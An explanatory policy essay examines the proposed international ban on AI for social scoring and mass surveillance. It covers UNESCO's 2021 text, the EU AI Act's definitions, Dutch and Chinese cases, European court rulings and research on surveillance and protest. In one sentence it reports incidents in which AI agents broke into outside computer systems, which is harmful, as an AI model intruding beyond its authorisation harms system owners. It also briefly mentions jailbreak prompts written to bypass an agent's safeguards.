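# The proposed international ban on AI for mass surveillance and social scoring

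## The proposal and the UNESCO text behind it

In AI policy, a red line is a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that its supporters consider unacceptable under any circumstances. One proposed red line is a worldwide ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Social scoring means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal traits, with consequences unrelated or disproportionate to their conduct. Mass surveillance means monitoring whole populations or places rather than individual suspects, though governments have never agreed on a definition.

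The proposal is a single line on the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. No draft treaty exists. To show that the ban has wide support, the campaign cites a sentence that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. Whether states have already agreed to the ban therefore depends largely on that sentence's wording, its legal force, and who accepted it.

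### What the campaign asks for

Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. By their count, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and two research institutes in Beijing. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

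The signed statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has four short paragraphs and mentions neither surveillance nor social scoring. The closest phrase is "systematic human rights violations", in a list of risks. The ban appears further down the website, in a list of frequently asked questions, which the organisers preface with a warning that the answers may not capture every signatory's views. Under the label "Mass surveillance", they give the example "Prohibiting the use of AI systems for social scoring and mass surveillance" and add in brackets "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states". Just above it, they note that "the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Malay Mail (2025) still listed mass surveillance and social scoring among the possible red lines in its coverage of the launch.

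The organisers sort their examples into red lines on uses, which limit what people and organisations may do with AI, and red lines on behaviours, which limit what an AI system itself may do. They list the surveillance ban under uses, but *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives surveillance as an example of both. As a red line on use, the rule would forbid anyone to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, regardless of the system's capabilities. As a red line on behaviour, it would require developers to build an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) so that it never tracks the neighbours' movements or monitors the street. The agent would have to refuse even if its user gave security as the reason or tried a "jailbreak", a prompt written to bypass its safeguards.

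A red line on use binds whoever deploys the system, while a red line on behaviour binds the developer, who has to show before release that the system will comply. The essay's writers concede that developers of today's large language models probably cannot show this. The rules also cover different conduct. A red line on using AI for mass surveillance would not cover a householder who tracks the neighbours, because that is not monitoring a population. A red line on behaviour would do little to stop an interior ministry that commissions its own face-matching system, because the ministry has no reason to order one that refuses to do surveillance. For state surveillance, the red line on use is therefore the one that matters, and UNESCO's sentence is also a red line on use.

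### What UNESCO adopted

Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) ends with the sentence "In particular, AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance ..." The paragraph belongs to the principle "Proportionality and Do No Harm", and the rest of it is about how to justify a choice of AI method. The method should be proportional to a legitimate aim, should not infringe the Recommendation's foundational values, and should suit its context and rest on rigorous science. A human should make the final decision when it is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death.

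A proportionality test is an odd place for a red line, which the campaign defines as a limit with no exceptions. The test exists to sort acceptable interferences with a right from unacceptable ones, and an interference passes if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance could be read as a ruling that these two uses always fail the test, which would give the campaign what it needs. It could also be read as only an illustration of the test, and a government could then argue that its camera network is proportionate and therefore isn't "mass surveillance". The first reading seems more natural, because the sentence contains no qualification. But the sentence uses "should not", which is weaker than the wording earlier in the same paragraph that the use of an AI method "must not violate or abuse human rights".

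They also did not define either term, in paragraph 26 or in the scope, values and principles around it, so a government can accept the sentence in full and still deny that it covers anything the government does.

The Recommendation is clearly voluntary, though its meaning is much less clear. In the adopting clauses, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, recommends that they "apply on a voluntary basis the provisions of this Recommendation", by legislation or any other steps required. UNESCO declared that the two practices should not happen but left each state to decide whether to act, so the campaign's organisers go too far when they write that the text "explicitly calls for prohibiting" them.

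The words "on a voluntary basis" were added during the negotiations and do not appear in the adopting clauses of the 2020 drafts. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), Russia proposed them to underline that the document is non-binding. Several states thought this was already obvious, but the meeting accepted the change. In August 2021, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2021) reported that many governments had insisted during the talks that the instrument was entirely voluntary.

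### Who the 193 were

The campaign's figure matches the UN News headline *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It is correct for November 2021, when UNESCO had 193 members and the General Conference adopted the text on behalf of them all. However, states do not individually sign or ratify UNESCO recommendations, so "adopted by all" describes a decision of the assembly rather than 193 separate commitments.

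Participation in the drafting was much narrower. By the rapporteur's count, 48 member states sent written comments on the first draft and 102 took part in the expert meetings that settled the text in April and June 2021, leaving 91 unrepresented at those meetings. Another weakness, which Inter Press Service pointed out, is that some member states carry out such surveillance themselves.

The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not among the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, and the rapporteur listed it with the Holy See as a non-member observer. It rejoined in July 2023, after the adoption. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026, the day the campaign's deadline expires.

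### Where the sentence came from

The ban entered the text between September 2020 and June 2021. Twenty-four independent experts appointed by UNESCO's Director-General wrote the early versions. In UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated May, paragraph 26 already contains a three-part test for choosing an AI method but does not mention scoring or surveillance. The experts then revised the text after a public consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments. The revision, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated September, adds a line on human control of life and death decisions but still does not include the ban. UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which the government experts approved on 25 June 2021, contains the ban in the same words as the final version.

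So the sentence was added after the independent experts had handed their draft to governments, either when UNESCO's secretariat worked states' comments into the text in early 2021 or during the talks that spring. Some evidence points to the spring. On 30 April, GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) quoted the line on life and death decisions from the draft then under discussion, and the wording had not changed since 2020. By 25 June, negotiators had extended that line to cover irreversible decisions, and the ban came directly after it. Between those dates, states had discussed more than 300 amendments to a section starting at paragraph 26. They may well have made both changes together, though GPD's quotation does not rule out an earlier date for the ban.

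This history helps the campaign in one respect, because the ban was added while governments were shaping the text and was not the independent experts' idea. It also seems to have met little opposition. The rapporteur recorded reservations from Russia, Iran, the United Kingdom, Singapore and others on matters such as privacy wording, whistle-blowers and gender diversity, but none on surveillance or scoring. The lack of recorded reservations is weak evidence that governments believed in the ban, since they could apply or ignore the text as they pleased, but it does suggest that none wanted to be seen objecting.

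When UNESCO presented the text, Gabriela Ramos, its lead spokeswoman for the guidelines, explained the ban by calling these technologies "invasive" and contrary to human rights and fundamental freedoms. She did not name any country or company that used them, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, proposed a similar limit before UNESCO did. Its Universal Guidelines for AI, published in October 2018, contain twelve principles, including a ban on "unitary scoring", under which no national government should set up or maintain a general-purpose score of its citizens or residents. This ban is narrower than UNESCO's sentence because it does not cover companies or mass surveillance. It is also more precise, since lawyers can get some idea from "general-purpose" of which scores are banned, presumably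 not including credit scores. The Global Call organisers cite the Guidelines, but only for a different principle, the duty to shut down a system that humans can no longer control.

In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a ban on AI applications that cannot operate in line with human rights law. She also called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that put human rights at serious risk, to last until adequate safeguards exist. Her office also asked for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. A moratorium ends once the safeguards are in place, so this request fell short of a red line. Her appeal came three months after negotiators had settled paragraph 26, so it cannot be the source of the sentence.

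### What became of the example

The campaign's later work has mostly been about other dangers. In the six months after the launch its organisers held six workshops in five countries, and they report that the same six risk domains came up independently at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
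- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Neither surveillance nor social scoring is on the list.

Participants did raise surveillance at one of the events that the organisers count. In December 2025 the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London that year, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries for a closed session on red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports the results, which cover all six of the campaign's domains and add two, control of critical infrastructure and "Human rights & justice". Under human rights, participants discussed a rule against using AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression, including by repurposing public surveillance infrastructure. The six domains are thus the ones the workshops had in common, so a topic discussed in London could still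 be left off the list.

The London rule also differs from the campaign's example because it depends on why the authorities are watching someone. A system that records everybody for traffic control or ordinary policing would not break the rule until someone used it against dissidents. The Future Society does not list social scoring among its red lines, and its staff caution that none of the listed red lines had full consensus among the participants. Some participants also questioned how far red lines based on human rights could reach in a world with many non-democratic states.

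The issue also arose outside the workshops. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their firms to uphold the same limits. The Global Call organisers present this as a sign that red lines are achievable, although it shows only one supplier setting terms for one customer. In July 2026 GPD (2026) still put biometric mass surveillance and social scoring first among the areas where, in its view, international bodies and civil society already broadly agree that red lines are needed.

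The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva that month, and the campaign had hoped that an outcome document would include clear and verifiable red lines. In October, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) still described the UN's universal processes on AI as young, and as a place where the efforts of smaller groups of states might eventually come together.

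AI came up in 128 of 194 national statements at the General Assembly that autumn, by the UN's count, against five delegations four years earlier, but the main themes were control, accountability and fair access. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, reported for Reuters that Secretary-General António Guterres used his last address to urge leaders to regulate AI. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, after incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the White House, said there that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation, and a treaty against surveillance would be a form of global governance.

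The example may be most likely to return at UNESCO itself, which has made red lines the theme of a subgroup in its AI ethics network of civil society organisations and academics. The Global Call organisers describe months of meetings and research in the subgroup to identify and refine possible red lines, but they cite no list it has produced.

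## What counts as social scoring and mass surveillance

UNESCO defined neither term, so anyone drafting the ban would need to find wording elsewhere. The obvious source is Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which lists AI practices that the EU forbids outright. It defines social scoring but not mass surveillance, although it bans two techniques that people often mean by that phrase. EU legislators amended Article 5 in July 2026 to cover AI-made sexual images but did not change the rules on scoring and face recognition, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

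### How the EU defines social scoring

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, break the definition in Article 5(1)(c) into three conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
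3. The score leads to bad treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or out of proportion to the person's behaviour (or simply unjustified).

The Commission reads most of these words broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Personal characteristics include income, address, health, debts and the type of car someone drives. Picking someone out for an extra fraud inspection is enough to count as bad treatment, even if it causes no damage. The ban still applies if an organisation buys the score from another company, or if an official takes the final decision but the score plays a sufficiently important part in it.

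The period-of-time requirement excludes a one-off rating from a single context. Nearly all other exclusions depend on the last condition, whether the treatment is justified and proportionate. Article 5(1)(c) lists no exceptions partly because its definition already contains this proportionality test, so the ban is less absolute than it looks.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as public bodies. The April 2021 proposal covered only public authorities and those acting for them, but legislators later dropped that limit. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, stresses that the law forbids certain uses of scores, not scoring itself. The same score can therefore be legal or illegal depending on how it is used.

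### A fraud score, worked through

Suppose a welfare agency wants to catch fraud in household allowances. It uses two years of benefit records, such as declared income, household size and past overpayments, to build an AI system that scores claimants, and it sends inspectors to those with the highest scores. The system classifies people over time by their personal characteristics, and an inspection counts as unfavourable treatment. But the agency is using the records to check eligibility for the allowance, which is why it collected them, and an inspection is a fairly mild consequence. The score therefore falls outside the ban, though the agency would probably have to meet the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include human oversight and data quality controls.

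Now the agency adds the nationality of each claimant's spouse, whether the household has an internet connection, and what the claimant does on social media. The inspections are the same as before, but the European Commission gives almost exactly this system as an example of prohibited scoring because the new data have no apparent connection to benefit fraud. The agency could also break the rule using only its original records, if it demanded several years of allowance back over a missing signature.

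"Unrelated" is harder to apply than this example suggests. Social media can help the agency detect fraud, for instance when a claimant who says she lives alone posts pictures of her partner at home. But if predictive value were enough to make data related, the ban would cover very little, since an agency has no reason to keep a variable that doesn't improve the prediction. The Commission seems to reject that reading, because it treats an internet connection as irrelevant without asking whether it predicts anything.

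But it offers no general test, and some of its examples are hard to reconcile. A system that watches migrants in a refugee camp and scores their risk of absconding may fall under the ban, while one that uses their behaviour in the camp to decide on resettlement falls outside it if the authorities follow migration law. The Commission considers the data relevant in the second case.

Ordinary credit scoring is legal for the same reason the agency's first model is. A lender who looks at income, spending and debts is using financial data for a financial decision, and EU consumer credit law forbids lenders to take information from social networks. A car insurer may raise a driver's premium when a device in the car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. But the Commission would prohibit a life insurer from using AI to set premiums from bank spending data that are irrelevant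 to eligibility.

### The Dutch cases

The Netherlands had systems of this kind before the AI Act existed. In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, often over small errors. A risk model that used nationality as an input helped officials choose whom to check. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The European Commission gives a closely parallel example of a score that fails on both grounds, unrelated data and disproportionate treatment. In the example, a tax authority sorts parents into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", partly by low income and dual nationality, then stops their benefits and denies them the standard arrangements for paying off debt.

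The same tax authority kept a register of fraud signals, the FSV, with data from its own files, other public bodies and third parties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority found that the register lacked a legal basis and a sufficiently defined purpose. That finding was based on data protection law, which applies whether or not a system uses AI.

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") is a harder case. It let Dutch authorities link records on work, tax, debts, housing and benefits to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted fraud prevention as a legitimate aim but found the system too opaque for anyone to check.

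Article 5 might not have stopped SyRI. A flag could lead to an investigation, which is enough to count as unfavourable treatment. But a statute listed the permitted categories of data, and the government could have argued that each was relevant to fraud. The Commission treats such a statute as a sign that scoring is lawful, if the statute itself complies with EU law. The Dutch court instead applied the ordinary proportionality test of human rights law.

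### China's social credit system

People often cite China as an example of social scoring, but researchers who study its system describe something different from the popular account, in which a computer gives every citizen a single score. The European Commission gives an example much like the popular account, without naming a country. In it, a government rates citizens on their social lives, online activity, purchases and punctuality in paying bills, and people with low scores have trouble with travel, loans, housing and jobs.

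The State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for social credit in 2014. Different ministries and cities then ran a loose collection of databases, blacklists and reward schemes, with no national score for individuals. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee, who studied the system in 2021 for MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, found that businesses were its main target. Much of the system is ordinary record-keeping that uses little or no AI.

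For individuals, the harshest part is the courts' list of people who can pay a court-ordered debt but do not. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities also scored their residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, gave each resident 1,000 points, then added points for things like volunteering and deducted them for things like traffic offences. In December 2020 the State Council told authorities that penalties for untrustworthy conduct must have a basis in law. The remaining city schemes appear to be mostly voluntary and to offer small rewards.

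Rongcheng's original scheme comes closest to the EU definition, because it rated people over time on their behaviour in many parts of life. Even a scheme with only rewards might qualify, since the Commission notes that preferential treatment for some people means less favourable treatment for others. It is less clear whether the debtors' list qualifies. Losing access to flights over an unpaid debt looks like punishment in an unrelated context, although the courts can reply that debtors should not spend money they owe to someone else. A simpler obstacle is that the AI Act covers only systems that infer their outputs from the data they receive, and looking up a name on a list involves no inference.

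A worldwide ban modelled on the EU's would leave out much of China's social credit system, which made social scoring famous. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits the EU's definition of social scoring better than the Chinese system does.

### What the AI Act bans instead of mass surveillance

The AI Act's preamble mentions "mass surveillance" as part of the reason for banning a single technique. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits using AI to build or expand a face recognition database by untargeted scraping, which means collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or from security camera footage. The European Commission's example is a company that gathers photographs from sites such as Facebook and YouTube so that customers can upload a picture and find a match. The ban has no exceptions, but it does not cover voice recordings, a search for images of one particular person, or old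 databases that nobody expands.

The other technique is live remote biometric identification, which usually means matching faces on camera against a database without delay. Article 5(1)(h) forbids its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding a missing person, or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
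- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Even for these purposes, the country must first pass a law that allows the practice, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

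In the Commission's examples, police may not use live face recognition to check the crowd outside a football stadium against a general watchlist. They also may not spend a weekend scanning a neighbourhood for a suspected burglar, because burglary is not one of the listed offences. But they may run face recognition on recorded footage afterwards, under the rules for high-risk systems, and a city may install cameras capable of live recognition. A shopping centre that looks for shoplifters on its own behalf does not break Article 5, though it may well break data protection law. If the police ask it to do the same, the ban applies.

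None of this binds intelligence services in their core work, because Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it also covers a private contractor who runs live face recognition to gather intelligence for a national agency. It covers social scoring as well. Ordinary policing stays inside the Act, and a company that sells one system to both police and intelligence services has to comply. Even so, the agencies that the Act leaves out probably run a state's most extensive surveillance programmes.

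### What the Strasbourg court allows

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, can review national security surveillance. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US and British programmes led to its main judgment on bulk interception, in which an agency collects large volumes of communications in transit and searches them for items of interest. In that judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (May 2021), the court found that the British system had fundamental deficiencies, including a lack of independent authorisation, and violated the rights to private life and free expression. Voorhoof (2021) notes that Britain had by then introduced new rules, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

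The Court condemned the UK's version of bulk interception but was willing to accept the practice with better safeguards. States have wide discretion over whether to have such a system and less over its safeguards, which judges assess against eight criteria, according to the barrister Milford (2021). Two summaries of the judgment have nearly opposite headlines, and both are defensible. Big Brother Watch, one of the campaign groups that brought the case, called its summary *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe's highest human rights court* (2021). The headline from the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian organisation, was that the Court sees no fundamental conflict between mass surveillance and human rights law.

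The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Glukhin had demonstrated alone in the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. By his account, which Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia* summarises, police identified him from images on the messaging service Telegram and found him several days later with live face recognition. The court ruled for him in July 2023. It found no "pressing social need" for the measures and warned that using the technology against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. The judges asked for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use, but did not rule the technology out, as Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia*.

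The AI Act would have prohibited only part of what happened to Glukhin. Live facial recognition in the metro would break Article 5, because an unannounced protest is not one of the crimes for which the Act allows it. But the European Commission considers a scenario based on his case, in which police identify a protester from recorded footage, and concludes that Article 5 does not prohibit this. The Commission doubts that such a search would be strictly necessary under data protection law, so the question is again one of proportionality.

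### Three test cases

If mass surveillance means monitoring whole populations or places instead of individual suspects, it should be possible to say whether a given practice counts.

In bulk interception, an agency copies the traffic on an internet cable, computers search it, and analysts read a small part. The European Court of Human Rights can find this lawful if an independent body has authorised it, even though it takes in the messages of many people who are not suspected of anything. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee argued in 2015 that this was neither blanket nor indiscriminate surveillance, because analysts read only a tiny share of the traffic. The disagreement is about whether monitoring starts when a machine scans a message or when a person reads it. AI weakens the committee's argument, because a language model can read and summarise far more messages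 than any team of analysts.

A **live face search for a missing child** has to compare every passing face with the child's photograph. The AI Act allows this, and the Commission requires police searching for a kidnapped child to set the area and duration of the search. By the definition above, the search is mass surveillance for a few hours, because it monitors a place. Drafters could exclude it by defining mass surveillance by its purpose, but then a government could present almost any camera network as a search for somebody. They could instead allow it as an exception, but then the ban would no longer be a red line in the campaign's sense.

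**AI analysis of purchased location data.** Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. A police force could buy a year of these records and use AI to work out who attends a particular mosque or went to a demonstration. It would intercept nothing and scan no faces, so neither of the EU's surveillance bans would apply. Article 5 also forbids using biometric data to sort people by religion or political opinion, but location is not biometric data. Data protection law would still apply to the police, while an intelligence agency would be outside the AI Act. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office in January 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. This is probably the clearest case of mass surveillance of the three, and Article 5 restricts it the least.

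### Why only one term has a workable definition

The EU could define social scoring because the definition depends on what happens to people after they are scored. A person who loses a benefit can point to a decision, and a court can ask which data went into it and whether the penalty was fair. Some cases will be borderline, but judges already handle similar ones under discrimination and data protection law.

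Surveillance can do harm even when no one makes a decision based on it. Someone who expects cameras to recognise her may stay at home on the day of a protest. A definition of mass surveillance therefore has to describe the surveillance itself, including how many people it must cover, for how long, and whether collecting data counts if nobody looks at it. Each choice could make an existing government programme illegal, which is probably a large part of why European law regulates particular techniques and safeguards instead. When the EU banned social scoring, no member state had a general citizen-scoring system to defend, but several had interception programmes.

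## Arguments for a universal ban and the objections

The case for a worldwide ban rests on four claims:

1. AI surveillance and social scoring do grave harm that is hard to undo.
2. Countries cannot prevent this harm by legislating separately.
3. Governments already agree that these practices are wrong.
4. The right response is an absolute ban rather than regulation.

Someone could accept the first claim but think national law is enough, or accept the first three but prefer regulation with strong safeguards.

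### Why the harm might be hard to undo

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, written by supporters of the campaign, warns that without red lines, harms from AI could become "widespread, irreversible, and destabilising". Harms from surveillance may be irreversible because people usually get rid of a bad policy by organising against it, and a government that can identify the organisers early can stop them. Most of the evidence for this comes from China.

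In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies gave to face recognition firms. They found that a rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, led security agencies in the affected prefecture (an administrative area below the province) to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter.

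Testing whether the technology then reduces unrest is harder, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most AI. The economists therefore used the weather. When protests are happening elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help to predict whether one happens in a given prefecture. Weather that favours protest produced less unrest where the police already owned a lot of face recognition, as it should if the technology works. One standard deviation more face recognition weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half if the police had bought cameras too. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign of better-run prefectures.

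Although the weather is random, the purchases are not, so a prefecture that buys a lot of face recognition may also pay more informers, which could produce the same pattern. Beraja and colleagues ruled out some alternatives, including past unrest and police hiring, but could not rule out all of them. They also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. A fall in protests over a few years does not show that the change is permanent.

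*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports a similar pattern with different data. It compares the locations of cameras found in 8.2 million street-view images with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests. Cameras reduced protests within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of them a few streets away, but cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. This supports aiming the ban at AI rather than at cameras.

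Surveillance in China also depends on people. A researcher writing for the Social Science Research Council found that more human agents made citizens' complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while more cameras did not. Governments also monitor these agents. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied 51,611 procurement contracts and found fewer protests in cities that digitally monitored their "grid workers", who watch households and settle disputes. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), the workers must carry phones that track their location and must upload photos to prove they are on patrol. A ban on monitoring the public might not cover a city that monitors its own staff.

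Surveillance can also change what people do long before they think of protesting. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney compared monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles before and after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched the US Department of Homeland Security's terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb". Average views fell by about a fifth. After allowing for the existing trend, Penney put the immediate drop at over 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during two wars in Gaza.

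The evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out that one article. The long-term trend shows no significant change when it is included, but without it the trend turns from a gain of about 41,000 views a month into a loss of about 26,000. Penney had no true control group, since online surveillance could affect every reader, so he used security-related and very popular articles for comparison. He measured reading rather than political activity. Readers were also reacting to news about surveillance that had been going on for years, so his results are weak evidence about programmes that stay secret.

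Xu (2023) offers a reason why digital surveillance might last longer than in-person surveillance. In an experiment, he gave college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance operations. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged political participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy. If this holds more widely, governments can deter opponents with software while provoking less anger than they would with informers.

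This evidence makes it likely that face recognition helps a repressive government stay in control, but not that its control becomes irreversible. The argument is weaker for social scoring, which the evidence does not cover. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did terrible harm to families, but it brought down the government, so the scoring had not disabled the opposition.

### Why national laws might not be enough

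The campaign's supporters argue that differing national rules are ineffective because the risks of AI cross borders, and that countries competing for leadership in AI will put speed before safety. The Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *Towards Human-Centered AI* adds that developers can move to countries with laxer rules, because writing software takes little equipment besides computing power.

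The international trade in surveillance AI is large. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215). China's deals were split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. But its surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely than its other high-technology exports to go to an autocracy or weak democracy. US exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest.

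*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* relies mostly on company announcements and news reports, which show that a sale took place but not how the buyer used the product. The price is known for only about 5% of the deals. Mature democracies averaged 18 deals each and other countries fewer than nine, so the trade is not mainly with dictators. Still, an earlier version of the paper, published by Brookings, argued that governments should regulate AI trade as they would products with global side effects. Export controls would be one way to do that.

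The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that Chinese equipment does improve other authoritarian regimes' surveillance, but that China's own system also depends on the Communist Party's organisation, which those regimes cannot buy. Some governments, however, may no longer need a specialised supplier. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that widely available language models can already sort text, map social networks and write code, all components of existing state surveillance systems.

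*AI-tocracy* provides some support for the worry about competition. Two years after firms won their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, they had produced about ten (49%) more software products than expected. The increase included commercial products, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. A country that bans such purchases on its own may therefore give up an industrial advantage to countries that don't.

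But a state that uses AI for mass surveillance or social scoring mostly harms its own residents, and other governments lose much less. By contrast, a dangerous virus released from a laboratory or a serious nuclear accident may kill people in every country, so every government has a selfish reason to want rules against them. Some surveillance does affect foreigners, such as bulk interception, which collects their messages as well as those of residents.

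States have already made treaties about how they treat their own people, such as the UN Convention against Torture, so this objection does not defeat the case for a universal ban. But it does weaken the claim that the ban is needed for the same reason as a rule on pandemics. Governments would have to join mainly because they think surveillance is wrong or because other countries press them to.

### How much states already agree

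*Towards Human-Centered AI* calls social scoring almost the only specific use of AI that the international community has agreed to prohibit. Its evidence includes China's support for the UNESCO text and a 2021 joint statement in which the United States (then outside UNESCO) and the EU described social scoring as a risk to fundamental freedoms and the rule of law. The article concludes that the world is still divided on biometric recognition.

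Some places outside the EU have since passed laws against social scoring. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its ban, now in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), uses the EU's language about unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment, and also covers scores that infringe a legal right. But it binds only government bodies, and only when they intend to assign a social score or something similar. The state attorney general must give offenders 60 days to fix the problem before suing, and individuals cannot sue.

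TRAIGA does much less about surveillance. It bars government bodies from using AI to identify people by biometric data, or by gathering images from public sources without consent, but only if the gathering would infringe a right the person already has. Its definition of biometric data also excludes anything generated from a photograph or video, which seems to leave out most face recognition.

Kazakhstan adopted an AI law in November 2025 that bans social scoring, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia's First AI Law*. The translation of the law on the legal website Zakonpravo follows the EU text closely in describing the people and behaviour covered, but adds "except in cases provided for by the law", so the legislature can permit a scoring scheme by passing a statute.

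Brazil's Senate unanimously approved Bill 2338/2023, which would ban social scoring, in December 2024, but the bill has not become law. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on it on 27 May 2026 but did not. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm TozziniFreire, reports that the Chamber had not set a new date by 21 August.

These laws show that the idea has spread beyond Europe, but not that governments agree on a rule. The Texas law doesn't cover companies, and Kazakhstan's exempts whatever Kazakh statutes allow.

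Another objection is that some of the states that adopted UNESCO's text practise mass surveillance themselves, often against minorities and dissidents, as Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* pointed out in 2021. UNESCO officials admitted to "difficult conversations" during the drafting but named no countries.

A supporter can answer that states often break rules they have endorsed, and that critics can cite the endorsement against them. This answer works better when the rule is clear enough for a breach to be obvious. *Towards Human-Centered AI* also proposes that certain bans should eventually become customary international law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. The objection is more damaging to this proposal, because custom develops from what states actually do, and many states carry out the kind of surveillance a ban would prohibit.

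The United States is a separate obstacle because its government objects to the forum more than to the content. In 2024 it backed a UN resolution that called on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" (Randolph and Rotenberg, *The AI Red Line Challenge*, 2024). It also supported the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which urges countries to consider whether they need moratoriums or bans.

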